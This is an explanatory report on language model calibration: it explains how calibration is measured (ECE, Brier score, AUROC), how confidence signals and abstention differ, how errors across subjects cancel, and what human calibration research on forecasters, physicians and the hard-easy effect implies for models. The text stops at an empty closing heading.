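# Why language model calibration varies across knowledge domains and recency

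## What calibration means and how it is measured

A language model is well calibrated when it is right as often as its confidence implies. If it gives a thousand answers with 90% confidence, about nine hundred should be correct. A model can meet this standard on average and still miss it badly on particular kinds of question, so 90% confidence may correspond to one level of accuracy on school biology and a very different one on a minor court ruling or last month's election. This variation has several competing explanations: confidence may barely change as questions get harder, training data may be sparse on obscure subjects without the model having any signal that they are, or training may reward guessing. Choosing between them requires attention to what researchers have measured, because "confidence" can refer to at least three different numbers, and the most common measure of calibration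 error can be zero for a model that misjudges its own reliability in every subject.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates why calibration matters with two models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so its users know which tenth to check, while the other is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The two models have the same accuracy score, and developers seldom publish the calibration results that would distinguish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had reported some for GPT-4. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often work with small open models or with commercial ones a generation or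 more old.

Developers make these models in two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor, called the base model, into an assistant, typically with example answers and rewards for good responses. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way. Calibration can change between the two stages.

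### Overconfidence, ECE, Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a model answers N questions. For question i, let $p_i$ be the model's confidence that its answer is correct, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The model is calibrated if, among the answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of sets of answers, not of single answers. It is also separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

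Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Overconfidence can be measured as average confidence minus accuracy, with a negative value indicating underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure, which comes from psychology, to 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

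Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the gap separately at each level of confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into M bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

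*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) helped make ECE the usual measure for neural networks, but it has known weaknesses. Because ECE uses absolute values, ten points of overconfidence count the same as ten points of underconfidence. The result also depends on where the bins fall. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

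The Brier score closes that last loophole. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. But it also reflects how hard the questions are. A model will usually have a lower (better) Brier score on an easy subject than on a hard one even if it is equally well calibrated on both, so raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare calibration across subjects.

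Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so subtracting ten points from every confidence leaves it unchanged but may change calibration a great deal.

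### How errors in two subjects cancel

Suppose a model answers 500 questions on geography and 500 on case law, and states 75% confidence in every answer. It is right on 90% of the geography questions and 60% of the law questions, which makes 450 plus 300 correct answers out of 1,000, or 75%. All the answers fall in one bin whose accuracy equals its confidence, so pooled ECE is zero. Yet the model is 15 points underconfident in geography and 15 points overconfident in law.

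Now compare a second model with identical answers that attaches 90% to geography and 60% to law:

| Measure | 75% on everything | 90% on geography, 60% on law |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in geography | −15 points | 0 |
| Overconfidence in law | +15 points | 0 |
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Pooled ECE does not reflect the improvement. The Brier score and AUROC do, but neither shows which subject was miscalibrated. Identifying the subject requires calculating overconfidence or ECE within each one.

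The errors in the two subjects cancel in ECE only if both subjects' answers fall in the same bin. If the model had given 82% confidence to its geography answers and 68% to its law answers, they would fall in different bins and pooled ECE would rise to 0.08. Pooled overconfidence would still be zero, since the average confidence would still be 75%.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found something similar in real models, without deciding in advance which subjects to compare. They trained a separate network to place questions with similar calibration errors near one another, then averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. They tested 12 base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the pooled figure by at least 0.06 (on a smoothed version of ECE). In those 18, the worst region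 held 41% of the test questions on average. Other combinations showed fairly uniform overconfidence, so little error cancelled out in pooling. The study did not include post-trained assistants, so it does not show how common the problem is in the models people use.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides a smaller example. The model was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was right every time, with mean confidence between 75% and 85%. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right 44.4% of the time, with mean confidence of 72.8%. That condition had only nine trials, so the exact figures should be given little weight, but an average across all conditions would have hidden this overconfidence.

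Calibration and discrimination also vary between academic subjects. *I-CALM* (2026) found GPT-4o mini notably worse calibrated on law and engineering than on most other parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured discrimination and found that the confidence of all four models it tested was least informative on science and technology. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) notes that easy domains, where accuracy is high, can dominate a pooled score and hide poor calibration in hard ones.

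One remedy is multicalibration, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes as calibration within every group on a chosen list, even where the groups overlap. If medicine is on the list, about 80% of the medical answers given with 80% confidence must be correct. However, someone has to choose the groups, and the questions on which a model is miscalibrated may not divide neatly by subject. In the example above, law is also the harder of the two subjects, and both models and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). The table therefore does not show whether the miscalibration is specific to law or would appear on any equally hard set of questions.

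### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All these formulas assume $p_i$ is known. Researchers obtain it in three main ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) classifies as probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns internally to the words of its answer. For an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens already written:

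$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to get the geometric mean probability per token. In a multiple-choice test, they may need only the probability of the option letter. Both measure how likely the model is to produce certain words, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true.

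Stated confidence is the probability a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the confidence users see, and it can be collected from any model that can follow instructions, including commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable. But it is rather coarse. On a life-expectancy task, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for models that reason at length before answering.

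The third signal is agreement among repeated answers. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measures what share of the replies match the most common answer. However, a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs that took 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Higher agreement still predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. With four options, agreement also cannot fall below 25%, so it must be recalibrated against known answers before it can be treated as a probability of being correct.

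Token probability and stated confidence can differ for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers therefore looked mostly underconfident after the bare question, but overconfident after the original prompt in all 20 model-dataset combinations. AUROC for token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence, so which signal was better on average depended on the prompt.

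Michael and colleagues found closer agreement for GPT-4o and two Llama models. ECE was similar for both signals, and token probabilities tended to be somewhat higher. But the models reasoned in writing first and often named the answer along the way, which distorts the token probability of the final choice. A difference between subjects is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher used the same signal, measured the same way, for all of them.

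### Why an abstention is not a probability

Many tests do not record the model's confidence and instead count abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. At best, an abstention shows that confidence fell below some threshold. If the threshold is 50%, an abstention at 5% confidence looks the same as one at 49%, and an answer at 51% looks the same as one at 99%. Calculating ECE from these results would require making up the missing confidence figures.

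The confidence threshold below which a model abstains also has to be estimated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for GPT-4o. The researchers asked the model 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. GPT-4o became more likely than not to abstain when its confidence, measured as rescaled token probability from the first round, fell below about 77%. The change was gradual. Ten more points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. The prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which may have raised the threshold. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence and moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%.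 This is good evidence that confidence drives abstention, at least in this setting.

In smaller models, the wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the stated threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, to abstain whenever their probability of being correct was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Larger models may well do better, but even when a model follows the threshold, its reply shows only whether its confidence was above or below it.

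Abstention counts show how a model balances wrong answers against declining to answer, but not whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For example, Anthropic tests its models on factual questions in 41 subjects and marks each response as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more right than Claude Sonnet 5 and also slightly more wrong.

### Obscure, recent and unanswerable questions

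A model may fail a factual question because the fact is obscure, because it is recent, or because the question has no answer. An obscure fact, such as the birthplace of a little-known official, is true but appears rarely in the training data. A recent fact dates from near or after the stated cutoff, the date at which the developer says the training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives this date as June 2026 for a model released on September 1. It separately lists June 2026 as the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge most complete and reliable. Researchers can also use accuracy on dated facts to estimate a measured cutoff, which may differ from the stated one. An unanswerable question may rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or ask about something nobody knows.

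Obscure and recent questions have correct answers, so a researcher can mark a reply right or wrong and compare the result with the model's confidence. More data or a web search could also help the model answer them correctly. An unanswerable question has no answer to look up, so the model should abstain or ask what the user meant. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, covers six situations: unknown answers, false premises, subjective matters, two kinds of missing detail, and events after pretraining. An overall abstention score from such a collection therefore mixes recent questions with unanswerable ones.

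A model that reliably recognises unanswerable questions may still have little idea which answerable ones it can't get right. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer each question, report that it had no definite answer, or report that it was beyond them. They scored the two kinds of report from 0 to 100, combining how many cases a model caught with how often its reports were correct. On questions that call for knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 at recognising unanswerable questions and 4.0 at recognising answerable ones it couldn't get right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. GPT-4o scored 78.2 and 66.6, so the size of the gap varies between models.

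## How well people judge their own knowledge in different fields

Psychologists who study confidence have also had to separate the effect of a subject from the effect of its difficulty. Overconfidence is much more common among people than good calibration or underconfidence, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decision-making. But the size of the error varies a good deal between tasks.

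### How confidence changes with difficulty

The best-known experiments appeared in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977). *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the field, had already set out the main results. Participants usually chose between two answers and then stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right.

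Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch. In the other, they studied stock-market charts and predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks right, which is about chance, but their mean confidence on the sketches was 68%, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

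A little real knowledge improved people's calibration in a handwriting task. Participants studied ten samples, then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten more. Those who studied correctly labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how many people answered them correctly, and people by how many questions they answered correctly. Among 50 psychology graduate students, mean confidence was 86% for the strongest students on the easiest questions and 68% for the weakest students on the hardest. Confidence fell less than accuracy did, leaving the strongest students substantially underconfident on the easy questions and the weakest substantially overconfident on the hard ones.

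Oskamp (1962), which Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe, found the same reversal in a clinical task. Undergraduates, trainee psychologists and experienced clinical psychologists judged whether each of 200 personality-test profiles came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. All three groups were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy profiles.

| Judges and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
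|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, children's sketches | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| Undergraduates, all personality profiles | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Strongest graduate students, hard questions | 69% | 71% | +2 points |
| Weakest graduate students, easy questions | 85% | 82% | −3 points |
| All three groups, easy personality profiles | 87% | 83% | −4 points |

Difficulty explains much of the variation in this table, but not all of it. The undergraduates and the strongest graduate students had nearly the same accuracy, but their overconfidence differed by six points.

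People tend to be more confident when questions are easier. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between mean confidence and accuracy. But confidence varied less than accuracy, with mean confidence ranging from 65% to 86% and accuracy from 43% to 92%. Some of this difference arises because the answer scale did not go below 50%, and random error in people's responses may account for more of it. Sorting the questions into hard and easy after people had answered them does not seem to be the cause. When 48 new participants took a test of only hard questions and 45 took one of only easy questions, calibration was essentially the same as on the hard and easy parts of a longer mixed test.

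In one experiment in the series, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. If experts have a better sense of where their knowledge ends, beyond just knowing more answers, these students should have been better calibrated on psychology, but they were not. The experiment covered only one field and one group of fairly junior experts, but it is the cleanest human test of whether the subject affects calibration when difficulty is equal.

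### Weather forecasters, physicians and bridge players

Studies of working professionals give a less uniform picture. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions, each weighted by how sure he was. Those marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those marked "doubtful" 78.7%. The US Weather Bureau later collected rain forecasts nationwide for the year to March 1968. For the period immediately after the forecast, stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for temperature as well as rain.

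Rain is harder to predict further ahead, but the average error in the Weather Bureau data grew to only 5 points by the third forecast period. This was partly because the forecasters used high probabilities less often for later periods. They lowered their confidence when they knew less, which the students in the laboratory did only in part.

Physicians did worse at estimating the probability of pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated this probability for patients who might have the illness. However, they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they appeared to use base rates (how common the illness was among such patients) correctly. In this report's terms, these findings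 suggest reasonable discrimination but poor calibration.

Physicians' stated probabilities reveal more about their confidence than their actions do. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, but the cutoff differed widely between physicians. It is therefore hard to infer a physician's probability estimate from an X-ray order, just as it is hard to infer a language model's confidence from its abstention.

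In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, Keren (1987) asked expert and amateur players to estimate the probability that a contract, the number of tricks one side has undertaken to win, would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

### Feedback, base rates and predictability

The usual explanation for these differences is feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out within a day whether it rained, and then makes a similar forecast again. A bridge player learns the result of a hand within minutes, but a physician who sends a patient home may never learn whether that was the right decision.

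Training experiments give this explanation some support. Adams and Adams (1958), as summarised by Lichtenstein and colleagues, had people decide whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each of five sessions, 14 participants saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Their calibration error fell by an average of 48%, while it rose by 36% among six people who did not see this information.

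Feedback on outcomes is not enough to make people well calibrated. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City, who presumably saw each day whether it had rained, gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found a similar bias in 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations. The Weather Channel's near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not, and overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. A physician who worries more about missing pneumonia than about ordering a needless X-ray has a similar reason to overestimate the probability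 of pneumonia.

Feedback is not always necessary for good calibration either. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no training in probability and no expertise in foreign affairs, but their 1,921 judgments were remarkably well calibrated except at the extremes and around 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this.

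Feedback can also correct people's average confidence while leaving them overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones. Clarke (1960) played words through headphones against background noise, and five listeners identified each word and rated their confidence. They had first taken twelve practice tests of 75 items, scoring themselves each time and checking whether each confidence rating had the right share of correct answers. Across all the words, every listener looked well calibrated. Word by word, they tended to be overconfident on words that were hard to make out and underconfident on clear ones. The practice feedback had pooled results from all the words, which hides errors of this kind.

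Base rates offer another route to good calibration, one that requires little skill. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster can simply say 20% every morning. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows what such forecasts lack. Let $n_t$ be the number of answers given with confidence $p_t$, let $\bar{y}_t$ be the share of them that are correct, and let $\bar{y}$ be accuracy over all N answers. Then

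$$\text{BS} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (p_t - \bar{y}_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (\bar{y}_t - \bar{y})^2$$

The first term depends only on overall accuracy. The middle term is calibration error. The last term is resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score. For rain forecasts, "accuracy" here means how often it rained. The forecaster who always says 20% has no calibration error and no resolution. In the earlier geography and law example, the second model's better Brier score came entirely from resolution.

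*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that US National Weather Service rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and skilful, meaning they did better than repeating the base rate, but were weaker on resolution and discrimination. Expertise in other fields can also improve some aspects of judgment more than others. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but their resolution was about as low as that of nonexperts, and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers.

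In *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002) reviewed research on professionals, including physicians and weather forecasters. They argued that experts focus on how strongly the case in front of them points to an outcome, and allow too little for how common the outcome is and how informative such evidence usually is. If so, people should overestimate rare outcomes and underestimate common ones. The physicians' overestimates of pneumonia fit this explanation, provided the illness was rare among their patients. But the same physicians seemed to use base rates correctly, which fits less well, and fear of missing a case might explain their overestimates just as easily.

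The argument also predicts that people will judge their knowledge poorly in fields where most evidence has little predictive value, even if they get plenty of feedback. Stock prices are public every day, for example, but they help little with the next prediction. In a study by Staël von Holstein (1972), participants distributed probabilities over five ranges of future price movement. They put everything on one range in only 40 of 7,896 cases, and were right in 12 of the 40. That they did this so rarely suggests they knew the market was hard to predict. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) found that people give more extreme probabilities when they see an event as knowable in principle, and more moderate ones when they see it as a matter of chance. People may be overconfident about trivia partly because every question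 has a definite answer that somebody knows, which they can easily mistake for a reason to be sure.

Feedback therefore only partly explains why people judge their own knowledge better in some fields than in others. It works best when it includes scores for their probability estimates, with separate scores for easy and hard cases, and when people have no reason to report higher or lower probabilities than they believe.

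### Thinking about missing information

People can also become less overconfident without any feedback. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) argues that people often neglect what they do not know, such as a missing fact that would change their confidence. Earlier explanations had concentrated on how people weigh the evidence they do have, especially their tendency to favour evidence for the answer they prefer.

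In one study, 134 students answered two-option trivia questions and listed their reasons for being more or less confident on three of them. On those three, mean confidence was 67.4% and accuracy was 62.2%, so the students were overconfident by 5.2 percentage points. They then rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). For each additional point in a student's average rating, overconfidence was 3.8 percentage points lower. Independent coders also judged how strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer, but these judgments did not predict overconfidence. The link between unknowns and lower overconfidence is only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may simply have mentioned more unknowns.

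Two experiments addressed that objection by asking some participants to list unknowns before they stated their confidence. In the second, Walters and colleagues randomly assigned 254 people to list unknowns, consider reasons for another answer, or do neither. They found that listing unknowns reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than considering the alternative did. Confidence fell in domains where people had been overconfident but did not change where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. A general instruction to be cautious would have lowered confidence everywhere, so the selective effect suggests that people had some information about the gaps in their knowledge but did not use it until asked.

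### Whether calibration carries over to another field

Adams and Adams (1961) tested whether calibration learned on one task transfers to another. Over four days, eight participants got feedback on their calibration as they estimated the share of blue dots in a display, judged general statements true or false, and lifted weights blindfolded. On the fifth day they judged pairs of words, and their calibration error was significantly lower than that of eight people who had received no feedback.

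Later results were less encouraging. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that the benefit of training carried over modestly to some tasks and not at all to others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, and the researchers could not explain why. The hard-easy effect may partly explain the limited carryover, since people who learn to lower their confidence on hard questions will do worse if they also lower it on easy ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already suggested that people might need separate training on hard and easy questions.

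In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of other aspects of judgment, such as whether their probabilities were consistent. But the superforecasters were selected for their ability, so the results do not show that practice in one field improves calibration in another.

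### What would have to be true of a language model

The hard-easy data apply to a language model only if its confidence also changes too little as questions get harder. Researchers can check this by comparing how much mean confidence and accuracy vary across sets of questions, as with the 21 and 49 points above. A model answering open questions can state any probability from 0% to 100%, so the scale would be a less likely explanation if its confidence varied too little.

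The record of weather forecasters applies to a model only if the model learns how its own probabilities turned out, which it does not in ordinary use. After it says it is 80% sure of an answer, the conversation ends and the model stays the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Pretraining does provide feedback somewhat like a forecaster's, on an enormous scale, by comparing each predicted token with the token that actually follows. But this feedback concerns which words come next, and a true answer and a common misconception may both be likely continuations. Developers can add feedback on whole answers during post-training. The results from Clarke's listeners suggest that this could correct a model's average confidence and still leave it overconfident on obscure questions, unless the feedback also rewards the model for distinguishing them from familiar ones.

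The results on missing information would apply to language models only if a model had some internal signal of what information it lacks, and if that signal were stronger on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Any capable model can write a plausible list of unknowns when asked, but the list improves calibration across subjects only if it lowers confidence selectively, as it did for the participants of Walters and colleagues. Lowering confidence equally on every question would leave the gap between subjects in place.

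Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show mathematically in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that someone who knows how all earlier events turned out should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, a person who sees no relevant difference between the events in a set should expect to be calibrated on them only if they regard the events as independent, meaning that the outcome of one would not change their probability for another. A model's answers within a narrow subject probably don't meet this condition. If its training data on one country's courts are thin, or stop before a major reform, many of its answers about those courts may be wrong for the same reason. A person who learned that the first ten answers were wrong would be less sure of the eleventh, but a model that never finds out doesn't have that reason to lower its confidence.

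## The view that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty

The simplest explanation for uneven calibration is that a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder, whatever the subject. This makes the model overconfident on hard questions, so its calibration is worse in subjects that have more of them. On this view, a model is overconfident about both minor court rulings and advanced chemistry because the questions are hard, and its worst-calibrated subjects are mostly its least accurate ones.

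### How a shallow slope produces both errors

Suppose a model answers several sets of questions. Let A be its accuracy on a set and C its mean confidence, and suppose that confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy:

$$C = a + bA$$

Overconfidence is C minus A, so

$$O = a - (1-b)A = (1-b)(A^{*} - A), \qquad A^{*} = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

If b is 1, overconfidence is the same on every set. If b is below 1, overconfidence grows as accuracy falls. It is zero at the crossover A*, positive on harder sets and negative on easier ones. With b at 0.5 and a crossover of 70%, for example, every ten-point drop in accuracy adds five points of overconfidence:

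| Set of questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Well-known court cases | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Minor court rulings | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

The same rule produced all three rows, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model has a blind spot about minor rulings.

This view is attractive mainly because one rule accounts for errors in opposite directions. A general habit of sounding sure would explain overconfidence on hard questions but not underconfidence on easy ones. The view can also be tested, because it predicts that a model will be equally overconfident on two subjects if it is equally accurate on them. The experiments of the 1970s found that people's confidence varies less than their accuracy, so the equation describes people reasonably well too. But it doesn't explain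 why b should be below 1.

### Random error and missing information

One answer is that stated confidence contains random error. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) set out to reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings. Some researchers started from the correct probability of an event and found people's estimates of it too cautious, while calibration researchers started from people's estimates and found them too confident given how often they were right. Erev and colleagues showed that random error in reporting can produce both results even when the underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated.

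For example, a judge might answer 300 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each of the first hundred, 75% on each of the second and 90% on each of the third. The judge senses these chances correctly but sometimes reports a neighbouring value. The judge reports 75% for a quarter of the 60% questions and a quarter of the 90% questions. Of the 75% questions, the judge reports 60% for a quarter and 90% for another quarter.

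The judge reports a mean confidence of about 86% on the easiest questions, where the true chance of being right is 90%, and about 64% on the hardest, where it is 60%. This is a hard-easy effect, with b equal to 0.75. But the judge seems overconfident at the top of the scale when the same answers are sorted by reported confidence. Answers reported at 90% are right about 86% of the time, because some are to questions with a true chance of 75%. Average confidence over all 300 questions is exactly right.

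For a language model, "error" here means anything that moves the reported number without changing the chance of being right, such as the wording of the prompt or a preference for round figures. Harvey (1997) objected that psychologists had set out to explain a bias in how people think, and that this account uses "overconfidence" for something quite different. The objection to the theory is fair, but a user who relies on an overconfident report of 90% is just as badly off whether the cause is error or bias.

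Confidence can also respond weakly because the judge has limited information about how hard the questions are. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), argue that people's estimates of their own performance are pulled towards what they expected beforehand. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$C = m + k(s - m)$$

where m is the accuracy the judge expects on a typical test, s is an imperfect impression of how this test is going, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the impression deserves. If the impression is right on average, b equals k and the crossover is at m. A judge who can hardly tell hard tests from easy ones should give nearly the same estimate for all of them.

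This kind of caution is sensible. If m and k suit the questions the judge usually gets, the errors on hard and easy tests cancel in pooled ECE, as they did in the geography and law example. But the judge's confidence will still be misleading on any test made up mostly of hard questions.

### Questions chosen to mislead

That last possibility underlies an objection to much of the research on people. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge their own knowledge well in familiar environments, and that psychologists made them look overconfident by choosing tricky questions. A quiz is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is.

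Their theory describes how confidence might come to match accuracy. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether one of them has a football team in the top division. Among pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 people where only one city had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this pattern picks the city with the team and feels about 91% sure. That confidence is justified across all such pairs, but it is too high on a quiz whose author favors pairs where the cue points to the smaller city.

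Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities of that size and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. They also asked 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students got 52.9% of the general-knowledge questions right with mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. They got 71.7% of the city questions right with mean confidence of 70.8%, so the overconfidence disappeared.

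But the city questions were also easier. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky pointed out in 1992 that the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were just as overconfident on these. That rules out the topic as the cause, but picking the hardest questions from a random set is also a form of selection, so the result doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty.

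In 1994, Juslin reported little overconfidence on randomly sampled questions. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 95 groups of participants who answered questions selected by researchers and 35 who answered random samples from a defined domain. Mean confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, which left overconfidence of 9 points and 1 point. To separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, the reviewers then compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore seems to matter beyond the difficulty it adds, although some overconfidence remained on hard questions that nobody had picked for being misleading.

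### Tests built to defeat models

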